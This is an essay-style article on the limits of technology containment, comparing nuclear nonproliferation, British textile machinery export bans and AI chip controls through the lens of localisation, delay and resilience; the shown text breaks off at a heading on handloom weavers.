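# Technology Diffusion and the Limits of Containment: Cases from Nuclear Weapons to AI

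## What makes a technology easy or hard to contain

Technology containment is the attempt to restrict a technology, or its dangerous uses, to those allowed to have it. Governments have tried it with textile machinery, nuclear weapons, encryption software and, since 2022, the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). Biologists tried it on their own research in 1974. Containment works against diffusion, the spread of a technology to more holders and users.

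One explanation for why some of these attempts lasted longer than others is that some technologies are more localised. A technology is localised when nobody can make or use it without a few scarce materials, machines, people or sites. Inspectors can watch a few sites but not every desk and garage. On this view, a controller can contain a technology only as far as it is localised, and where control merely slows the spread, the outcome depends on what society does with the delay. This leads to two policies, nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation means stopping additional actors from getting the technology, which can give society time to build resilience, the capacity to withstand, recover from and adapt to harm from a technology that has already spread.

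Most of the technologies that worry controllers are dual-use, meaning that the same item serves peaceful and harmful ends. Controllers therefore usually target particular uses, since a complete ban would hurt the legitimate users, who are often the majority. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, by Harris, Acton and Lin, cites two definitions of the term. The European Commission applies it to goods with both civil and military uses, while a 2004 report on biology by the US National Academy of Sciences contrasts human betterment with bioterrorism. Dual use also limits what inspectors can learn, because finding the equipment does not reveal what its owner intends to do with it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting worry in arms control that a state might build weapons under the guise of a peaceful nuclear, chemical or biological programme.

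### Materials, machines, skills and information

Harris and colleagues list materials, equipment, and "information or knowledge" as things a controller can restrict. The last item needs to be split, because knowledge stored in a file behaves differently from a person's skill. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define explicit knowledge as anything that people can put into words or symbols and then store and copy. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not convey.

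| To be held | Cost of one more copy | Visibility | Holders | Can the controller reverse a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | High if someone must mine and refine it | High: large plants, physical traces | Few | Often, by seizing the stock |
| Machine | Moderate for a firm with a specimen and good engineers | High at the border, lower once installed | Few makers, more owners | Partly: the machine, but not what its owner learned from it |
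| Skill | Months or years of training | Low: it travels with a person | Trained people and their pupils | No, though it fades without practice |
| Information | Close to nothing | Very low: the original stays where it was | Anyone with a copy | No |

A technology is easiest to contain when it depends on a scarce material, as nuclear weapons depend on uranium and plutonium, because users consume the material and have to come back for more. A machine is harder to contain because it keeps producing after the sale, and a buyer can take it apart and build a second one. When controls on a machine do work, they usually rely on a chokepoint, a step in making the technology that few suppliers can perform and that someone can therefore watch or block.

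Skill spreads more slowly than many machines do, but it is harder for a government to contain. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator invented at Berkeley. The Berkeley group published many papers on it, yet builders elsewhere often failed until they hired someone who had worked on one. Most of the delay comes from the difficulty of learning the skill, and a government can add only a little to that, because employees carry what they know across borders and no court can order them to forget it.

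The difficulty of acquiring tacit knowledge also fades with time. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine that laboratories now buy. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but the programme will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. In one respect, though, skill is easier to get rid of than a document. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers stop work and train no successors, a later generation would have to do something close to inventing the weapon again.

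Information is harder to contain than physical material because it can be copied. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and recovering one copy leaves any others in circulation. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) notes that building autonomous drones on the scale of swarms may take the resources of a large actor, while the software that steers them spreads easily by copying. He adds that destroying capabilities and know-how once they have spread may be much harder than preventing their spread.

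The order in the table is a tendency, and some things don't fit it well. A pathogen is a material, but it copies itself, so it belongs closer to information than to uranium.

Real technologies need several of these things at once, so a controller has to hold only one of them, provided that users cannot do without it. Online gambling in the United States is an example. A 2006 law barred banks and card companies from processing the payments and did not try to suppress the websites, which are information. Some gamblers found ways around the law, but Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, judges that it kept a market aimed at Americans from growing.

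Sandberg reviewed a long list of bans, from margarine in Canada to blinding laser weapons, and concluded that bans can work where the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where one body both decides and enforces. They tend to fail where people can develop the technology in small, cheap facilities, the incentive to have it is strong, and many parties are involved. None of the bans he reviewed was completely effective. Demand matters as much as whether the technology is confined to a few places, so a ban on something hardly anyone wanted, such as human reproductive cloning, is weak evidence that bans work.

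In *Concluding Observations*, Harris ranks nuclear technology as the easiest for governments to control, followed by biological and then information technology. She counted 15 countries with plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, while dangerous pathogens were held in a wide range of laboratories in many countries, and some fifteen billion devices were connected to the internet. She found no chokepoints for cyber weapons and therefore thought it nearly impossible to control their development. The ranking fits the localisation argument well but cannot prove it, because the three technologies differ in other ways. For example, governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, and everyone knew from 1945 what it could do.

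### Suleyman's containment problem

The best-known recent statement of the pessimistic view is *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, and Michael Bhaskar. They use "containment" more broadly than the definition above, to mean the ability to monitor, curtail, control and if necessary close down a technology. Their "containment problem" is technology's tendency to spread widely and have effects that nobody can predict or control. Almost every foundational technology, they write, "gets cheaper and easier to use, and ultimately it proliferates, far and wide". They expect AI and synthetic biology to follow the same course, driven by rivalry between states, profit and an open research culture.

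They argue that four features make these two technologies harder to contain than earlier ones: they have uses nearly everywhere, improve very fast, let a small actor do disproportionate harm, and act with growing autonomy. The book's first chapter is accordingly titled "Containment Is Not Possible", but a later one is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". Suleyman acknowledges this contradiction and considers it honest.

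In *AI's Wave*, their 2024 review in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs wrote that professional historians would find the image of successive waves simplistic. They did not develop the point, but one possible objection concerns how the examples were selected. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies (those with uses across the whole economy), all of which spread around the world. A technology that only a few people or countries used would not have made the list. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often determined attempts at control fail, and it doesn't show how long the technologies took to spread.

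Mitcham and Fuchs mainly object to Suleyman's remedies, several of which they call naive. Suleyman wants an Apollo programme for AI safety. They respond with the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon, which was a daunting engineering problem, and raising people out of poverty, where the parties disagree about what a solution would be. They think an international safety programme is more like the poverty problem. They also ask who would carry out the plan. Suleyman's "we" refers at different points to the authors, engineers, the West and all humanity, and he concedes that no functioning "we" exists yet.

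This criticism is fair to the programme as a whole, but it is weaker against one modest item in it. In Bhaskar and Suleyman's summary of the book, the third of ten measures is the use of chokepoints "to buy time for regulators and defensive technologies". That requires only that a few states or firms control one scarce resource for a while, which is consistent with the technology eventually spreading.

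### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a controller with a good chokepoint has to decide when to use it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why this is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology, and they seldom do. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify changing it. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

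Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the car's design and use, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Decades later the effects were easy to list, but the car had become entrenched, because other technologies had come to depend on it and changing one meant changing many. Entrenchment is also political, since firms and users acquire an interest in keeping things as they are. For containment, entrenchment means that more and more actors hold the technology. The evidence that would justify a restriction tends to come from the wide use that the restriction was meant to prevent.

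Collingridge advised giving up on prediction and favouring technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct. Croy objects that this still requires prediction, since nobody can tell how much to spend on being able to correct mistakes without some idea of how bad they will be. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because foresight comes in degrees. The consequences of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car were in 1908.

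Later experience supports him. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that industrial democracies often managed new technologies well. A new factory may use an unfamiliar process, but its fumes and wastes do harm in ways that chemists already understand, so regulators don't have to wait for the damage before acting. However, Parson's list of hard cases includes "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which is a fair description of AI.

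### Delay and the time that defences need

The claim that technologies spread by default is about the eventual outcome. Sandberg discusses a stronger claim, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture": unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. Even if this conjecture is true, a controller can still affect when people obtain a capability, and the timing matters if somebody is building defences in the meantime.

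Let D be the time for which control holds back the spread, and A the time that defences take to build, both counted in months from the day the control begins. Assume for simplicity that without control the technology would spread at once. Then the delay is enough only when

D ≥ A.

If D is smaller, society spends A − D months exposed.

In a hypothetical example, someone builds a device that opens every electronic door lock of a common type, and a country has 10 million of these locks. The device needs a component that only one factory makes, and the government forbids the factory to sell it. A foreign rival needs 24 months to learn to make the component, after which anyone can buy the device, so D = 24. Locksmiths start work on the first day and replace 250,000 locks a month, so A = 10,000,000 ÷ 250,000 = 40. When the device goes on general sale, they have replaced 6 million locks. The other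 4 million are still vulnerable and will take another 16 months to replace.

The government can change either number. It might lengthen D to 40 months by persuading the rival's government to join the ban, or it might pay for more locksmiths. If they replace 420,000 locks a month, A falls to just under 24 months and the original ban is long enough. But if this faster programme begins six months after the ban, 2.44 million old locks will still be in place when the device goes on sale.

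Sandberg uses the term "differential technology development" for the general strategy of speeding up protective technologies while holding back dangerous ones. AI researchers use a related term, "adaptation buffer", for the time between when a dangerous AI capability is first seen and when it becomes widely available.

The inequality leaves out several complications. Some dangers have no known defence, so A is infinite and only lasting containment or deterrence can help. Secrecy that lengthens D can also lengthen A, because locksmiths who may not handle the device will design the new lock more slowly. And a shortfall is not always a disaster. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up, and Parson counts the result as a success, provided that nature does not collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime. Much therefore depends on whether society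 can repair the harm done during the exposed months.

We can compare historical attempts at control on these terms by asking what the controller had to hold, how many people or organisations held it, how long control delayed the spread, and whether anyone used that time to work on A. The first two questions measure localisation. The answer to the third is D, which is usually the hardest to establish because it requires estimating when the technology would have spread without any control. High costs or lack of interest may explain a long wait better than any ban does.

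## Nuclear weapons: control through a scarce material

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a technology that governments have contained, although the physics behind them was never much of a secret. On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, its official account of the bomb project, and physicists elsewhere already knew many of the principles. Eighty-one years later, nine states have nuclear weapons. According to the localisation argument, the number is this small because of the material the weapons require. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, neither of which can be mined, and for decades only large industrial plants could make them.

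Only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with a different mass) that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment, the process of separating them, has to rely on their very small difference in mass. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then has to extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

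In the 1940s nobody could have hidden either route for long. The K-25 enrichment plant in Tennessee was a U-shaped building with arms half a mile long. Reactors give off heat, and reprocessing releases gases that instruments can pick up at a distance. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the system of control that grew up around these materials as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders can't get without them. (The article argues that AI has no such input, advanced chips being the nearest candidate.)

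### How inspectors keep count

An enrichment plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for weapons. Governments chose to let states have the material and to count it, rather than ban such plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, does the counting under rules known as safeguards. The IAEA's report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), lists what a state must provide under these rules: accounting reports on its nuclear material, design information for its facilities, and access for inspectors to check both.

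Inspectors compare the plant with the drawings, to make sure that material has no undeclared way out. Then they check the books. For any period,

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock).

Suppose a storage site begins the month with 500 kg of material, receives 40 kg and ships 60 kg. It should end the month with 480 kg. If inspectors measure only 477 kg, they have to decide whether somebody took the missing 3 kg or the scales and samples were slightly inaccurate.

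How much 3 kg matters depends on the material. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that a state could make one nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of this amount within about a month if the material is nearly weapon-usable, and within a year if it is low-enriched fuel.

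Accounting is weakest at big plants. A hypothetical reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even with honest bookkeeping. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

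These safeguards cover only material that states have declared. Iraq accepted inspections through the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If a state doesn't apply it, the IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that the state has no undeclared material.

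### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first proposal for international control went much further than inspection. In March 1946 a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, reported to a committee led by Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking. The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police nationally owned plants, because the inspectors would have to work out what each government intended. Their Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed instead that an international authority should own or control the uranium mines and run every plant able to make weapons material. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if a government seized the plants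 on its soil, other countries would be alarmed and would still have plants of their own.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to present the plan, took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing weapons first. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Its programme was already under way when Baruch spoke, and probably no wording would have persuaded Stalin to stop it while the Americans still had a monopoly.

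By March 1963 Britain and France had the bomb as well. President Kennedy told a press conference that month that he was haunted by the feeling that, unless efforts to prevent proliferation succeeded, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975.

The main effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards and promise not to acquire such weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

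In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common conditions for sales, including safeguards on what they sold and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Exporters have tended to tighten the rules after a failure. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery cites the discovery of Iraq's secret programme and of the Khan network, a smuggling ring described below, as examples.

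Kennedy had feared that there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. By that year, six states had tested a device, and most analysts believe Israel had built weapons without announcing them. Pakistan and North Korea have since become nuclear powers, while South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it. No state has become a nuclear power since North Korea's first test in 2006.

The difference between Kennedy's number and the real one is a poor measure of what control achieved, though it is often used as one. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to pick a high figure. His figure also depended on how many states would be able to build the bomb, and ability turned out to be a poor predictor of which states would build it. Montgomery cites the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who observed that the gap between the number of states able to make nuclear weapons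 and the number that have them has grown constantly. If the material alone explained the low number of nuclear-armed states, that gap should have stayed small.

### Centrifuges

The gap grew partly because enrichment became easier. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that pushes the heavier uranium isotope outwards, and an enrichment plant links many of them together. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), a blog post based on research by the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, compares early enrichment, which used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit, with what was possible by the 1960s. A few dozen technicians and a handful of engineers could then build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year.

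A plant of that size is much harder to find, and its builder may not need to buy anything that exporters control. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret studies by the American and British governments. By his count, reported in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now muster. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

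If he is right, the material is still scarce, but the chokepoint is mostly gone. However carefully inspectors count the uranium in declared plants, a government that wants a bomb can build a small undeclared one.

The claim that nearly all states could build a centrifuge is better supported for those that have done so than for those that have never tried. Kemp himself excludes states that can't run a research and development programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose own political and bureaucratic institutions held them back, and he accepts that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. A weapon also requires more than enriched uranium, and the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi found in weapons design remains a separate obstacle.

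### The Khan network

The A. Q. Khan network is the best test of what happens when centrifuge technology leaks. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge plans in the 1970s from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues that this slowed the buyers down, although it is usually considered a disaster for nonproliferation.

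He divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In the first, new users get access to it, and a leak completes only this stage. They then put it into production, and in the third stage they fit it into the rest of their programme. In the last stage, which he calls stabilisation, other states react and try to contain or reverse the spread.

Khan's customers had trouble enriching uranium with the centrifuge design he stole. Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete and partly wrong. They also didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped work on a simpler centrifuge to copy the stolen one. Montgomery cites an estimate by Kemp that the copy took six years, against an average of two for countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own. Iran recognised that its first model was poor but did not test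 one based on a new design until 2009. Libya never got a working enrichment programme. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure and trained people.

The network also made its customers easier to watch, because they all needed the same parts and intelligence agencies learned what to look for. By 2000 the American and British services knew that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. In 2003 they followed centrifuge parts from the factory and had the ship carrying them, the BBC China, intercepted. Libya gave up its programme that December.

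Montgomery calls the net effect a nonproliferation success, which seems too generous. The comparison of six years with two shows that copying a difficult design was slower than developing an easy one. It doesn't show that Libya, which could do neither, would have had a centrifuge programme without Khan. His network may have created the Libyan programme that its exposure later ended. Pakistan did get its bomb. North Korea chose a better design, soon made the parts at home, and gained a second source of weapons material, though its first test in 2006 used plutonium.

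The two-year average also weakens the case for crediting export controls with the delay. If a competent state can build a simple centrifuge in two years in its own workshops, controls on foreign parts will mainly affect states that try to buy those parts abroad. These do seem to be the states that controls have slowed most.

### Supply or motive

Jenkins notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American nuclear specialists have disagreed since 1945 over whether to restrict the technology or to influence states' desire for the weapon. Kemp favors addressing the desire. Most countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon, and a lack of technology does not explain why. In the interview with MIT News, Kemp suggests that they valued their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States more than a weapon they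 did not urgently need, and that the general condemnation of nuclear weapons after 1945 also influenced them. He wants policy to focus on reducing the threats that make states want the bomb and on making it shameful to seek one.

Montgomery also finds that weak motives mattered. Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany explored nuclear weapons and went no further, and Brazil and Argentina pursued them only to a limited extent. He warns, however, that lack of motive is inherently difficult to study. A historian may reason in a circle, concluding that a country didn't want the bomb very much because it stopped, and then using that weak desire to explain why it stopped.

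The two explanations also overlap, because a government's willingness to continue depends partly on how hard it will be. Controls make a programme slower and more likely to be discovered. During the extra years, a new leader may take over, an ally may offer protection, or other states may find out and offer a deal, as happened with Libya. A determined government will probably still build a weapon, as North Korea did despite poverty and sanctions.

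By Kemp's dating, the difficulty of making the material held back most states for some 30 to 40 years after 1945. Nobody built a defence in that time that could stop a large nuclear attack, so in the terms of the previous section A was, in practice, infinite. Governments used the time to change what other governments wanted. By the mid-1980s, when centrifuges had come within reach of many states, more than a hundred had joined the NPT, and many of the most capable had an American security guarantee. Much of the restraint that has lasted since then probably rests on what governments did during the delay. This is an inference from the order of events, and some of these states might have abstained without the controls.

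### Enforcement and the strikes on Iran

A system that allows states to hold dual-use plants needs a way to deal with a state that stops cooperating. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't force a state to admit inspectors, so enforcement falls to other governments, which can make serious mistakes. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States cited Iraqi orders of aluminium tubes as evidence of a centrifuge programme, but the tubes were for rockets, as Montgomery notes.

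On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had failed for years to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

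The strikes also ended most of the inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in September 2025, but Iran cancelled them in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent on the day the first strikes began. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities if Iran enriched it further. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the agency and Western powers believe most of this uranium survived.

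Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the IAEA has lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of where material is, for all the declared material at the affected sites in Iran. The agency also doesn't know exactly where a fourth enrichment plant is. Iran declared this plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing started, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so they don't know how many centrifuges it has.

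The strikes therefore removed the large, visible plants but left the controllers unsure about what is easiest to hide: the material, spare centrifuges and what Iran's engineers know. The strikes may still have delayed an Iranian bomb by years, but nobody can reliably estimate the delay while the stock is missing. Being bombed may also give a government a stronger motive to build a nuclear weapon. Iraq, for example, put more money and people into a secret programme after Israel destroyed its Osirak reactor in 1981.

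Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman blamed any non-compliance on the American and Israeli strikes. The strikes are a reasonable explanation for the loss of access since June 2025, and IAEA member states have resolved that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. But the strikes can't explain the Board's finding, which came the day before the first one.

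The Board waited 15 months before it acted on that finding. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement, published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the Board had repeatedly put off reporting Iran to the Security Council to give Iran time to change course, and that this patience had brought no improvement. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran. Liechtenstein (2026) explains in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* that sanctions are unlikely to follow because Russia and China can veto them. In the following quarter the agency inspected only one Iranian site, the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

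The treaty is under strain but remains in force. In May 2026 its five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time running. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes the conference president calling this "disastrous for this regime". The main obstacle was a paragraph on Iran's non-compliance, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The failure changed no state's obligations, and no party withdrew after the two previous failures.

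Iran's withdrawal from the NPT would do more damage. PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that lawmakers submitted a bill in September to leave the treaty. In November, the head of parliament's national security committee said that parliament could pass such a law quickly once the country's leaders decided to, according to the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea, the only state ever to announce its withdrawal, did so in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. If Iran followed, the IAEA would lose its legal claim to the inspections it is now asking for.

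## British textile machinery: export bans abroad and displaced weavers at home

For more than a century, Parliament tried to keep British manufacturing machinery, and the workers who understood it, inside the country. Machinery was harder to contain than nuclear material, which comes from a few large plants, because by 1788 Britain's spinning factories already employed about 60,000 people, any of whom could look at the machines. Within Britain, little slowed the machines' spread, and hand weavers lost most of their income. The industry is therefore a test of containment abroad and of the idea that slower spread at home gives people time to adjust.

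### The laws

The first of these laws, in 1695, banned the export of frames for knitting stockings. An act of 1719 (the statute book dates it to 1718) forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France and other rival countries, and punished anyone who enticed them. Parliament was then mainly concerned with iron founders and watchmakers. Later acts responded partly to recruiters such as John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* recounts how he spent decades finding English workmen for the French government and obtaining samples of their tools. In 1749 Parliament made it a crime to entice away a worker from any British or Irish manufacture. In 1774, as machines were taking over cotton spinning, it banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen.

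*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws of this kind between 1695 and 1799. Under an Irish act of 1785, a recruiter who persuaded a textile worker to emigrate faced a £500 fine and a year in prison. Parliament let skilled workers leave freely from 1824 but kept controls on machinery exports until 1843.

Officials had no good way to recognise skilled workers among departing passengers. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and appears in the government's own emigration returns. By the following March he had built a spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spins many threads at once, in Philadelphia. A cutler named Samuel Mearbeck left with his tools. When customs officers in Boston asked whether he had sworn a false oath to leave England, he quoted a satirical poem that blames whoever imposes an oath, and they laughed.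 Smugglers also loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even get insurance, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's research.

In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) concludes from the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the controls, that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. One contradiction was that between 1824 and 1843 Britain let mechanics who could build spinning machines go to France but banned the export of the machines themselves. According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, many manufacturers also opposed the export ban, partly because it lost them customers and partly because it pushed other countries to develop their own machines.

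### Slater, Cockerill and Lowell

The best-known leaks came through people who emigrated. Samuel Slater had learned the trade in a Derbyshire mill that used the water frame, Richard Arkwright's powered spinning machine. He decided to emigrate after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a machine builder, John Hague, with £100. Slater landed in New York in 1789 and went on to Rhode Island, where the merchant Moses Brown had bought copies of Arkwright's machines but could not get them to work. Slater built new ones, and they were spinning cotton by the end of 1790.

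William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, reached Verviers, in what is now Belgium, in 1799 and built wool-spinning machines for manufacturers there. He later opened a machine works in Liège, and his family sold machinery across the continent. Britain's export ban could not stop these sales because the machines were made abroad.

Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills in 1810 and 1811 and came home with the design of the power loom, which weaves cloth by water or steam power. He and the mechanic Paul Moody had one working at Waltham, Massachusetts, by 1814.

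The countries that gained from these leaks soon tried to prevent further ones. French employers used contracts, debts and a passport system run jointly with the police to keep their British workers from leaving. In 1788 Pennsylvania passed a two-year law to keep manufacturing machines in the state. It exempted the hand cards used to comb out fibres before spinning, because Philadelphia made enough to supply the continent and sold many elsewhere.

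### How long the bans delayed rivals

The dates in Jeremy's work, together with those of Slater's and Lowell's mills, allow a rough estimate of the delay for the United States.

| Machine | British patent | First built in the United States | Lag | Who brought it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | 1770 | 1774–75 | 4–5 years | Joseph Hague, an emigrant |
| Water frame | 1769 | 1790 | 21 years | Samuel Slater, an emigrant |
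| Power loom (William Horrocks's design) | 1802 | 1814 | 12 years | Lowell, with a local mechanic |

Emigration was illegal throughout, and so was exporting cotton machinery from 1774, yet the water frame's 21-year lag was about four times as long as the jenny's. Much of the difference came from the machines themselves. A competent carpenter could build a jenny, while the water frame needed accurately made rollers and a mechanic who knew how to set them. The War of Independence also took up eight of the 21 years. The power loom's 12-year lag overstates the delay, because Britain itself had only 2,400 power looms in 1813.

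The jenny took four or five years to cross the Atlantic, and would probably have taken much longer if the law had been the main obstacle. That is a reasonable upper limit on how long the law alone could delay a simple machine, since some of that time must have gone on ordinary things like hearing about the machine and deciding to emigrate. The law probably delayed more complex machines further by making good mechanics scarcer and more expensive abroad. I estimate that the bans themselves caused a few years' delay in most cases, though nobody can cleanly separate their effect from that of the war and the shortage of American capital.

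A smuggled machine shows more directly that a lack of know-how was a stronger barrier than the law. In 1783 someone shipped a spinning mule, a newer machine that made finer yarn, to Philadelphia despite the export ban. But Joseph Hague, who had built a jenny nine years earlier, could not put the mule together.

In 1824 a parliamentary committee asked engineers and manufacturers whether foreigners could copy British machines. Henry Maudslay, London's leading toolmaker, thought the French needed only drawings from encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow disagreed, saying that even a scale model was not enough and that a copyist needed a full-size machine. The Manchester millwright William Fairbairn said the French had obtained English machines but had "failed in setting them to work". Jeremy suspects Maudslay judged foreign workshops by his own, which had precision metal-cutting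 tools that his rivals lacked.

Jeremy also distinguishes two stages in the transfer of a technology. At first, someone who already understands the technology has to be there. Once local mechanics have learned the system, they can pick up improvements from drawings and sample machines, and he thinks the Americans and the French were reaching that point by the 1820s. Skill was therefore the stronger barrier, but that barrier was weakening by the time Parliament abandoned the law.

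Britain kept its lead for decades anyway, mainly by continuing to improve the machines. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2017) measures a loom's speed by how many times a minute the shuttle crosses the cloth, averaged over the working day. Horrocks's loom of 1802 averaged 35. British looms reached about 100 by 1836 and 200 by 1860, so foreign copies of any one design were soon outdated. Cotton goods grew from 6 per cent of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42 per cent thirty years later.

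### The handloom weavers

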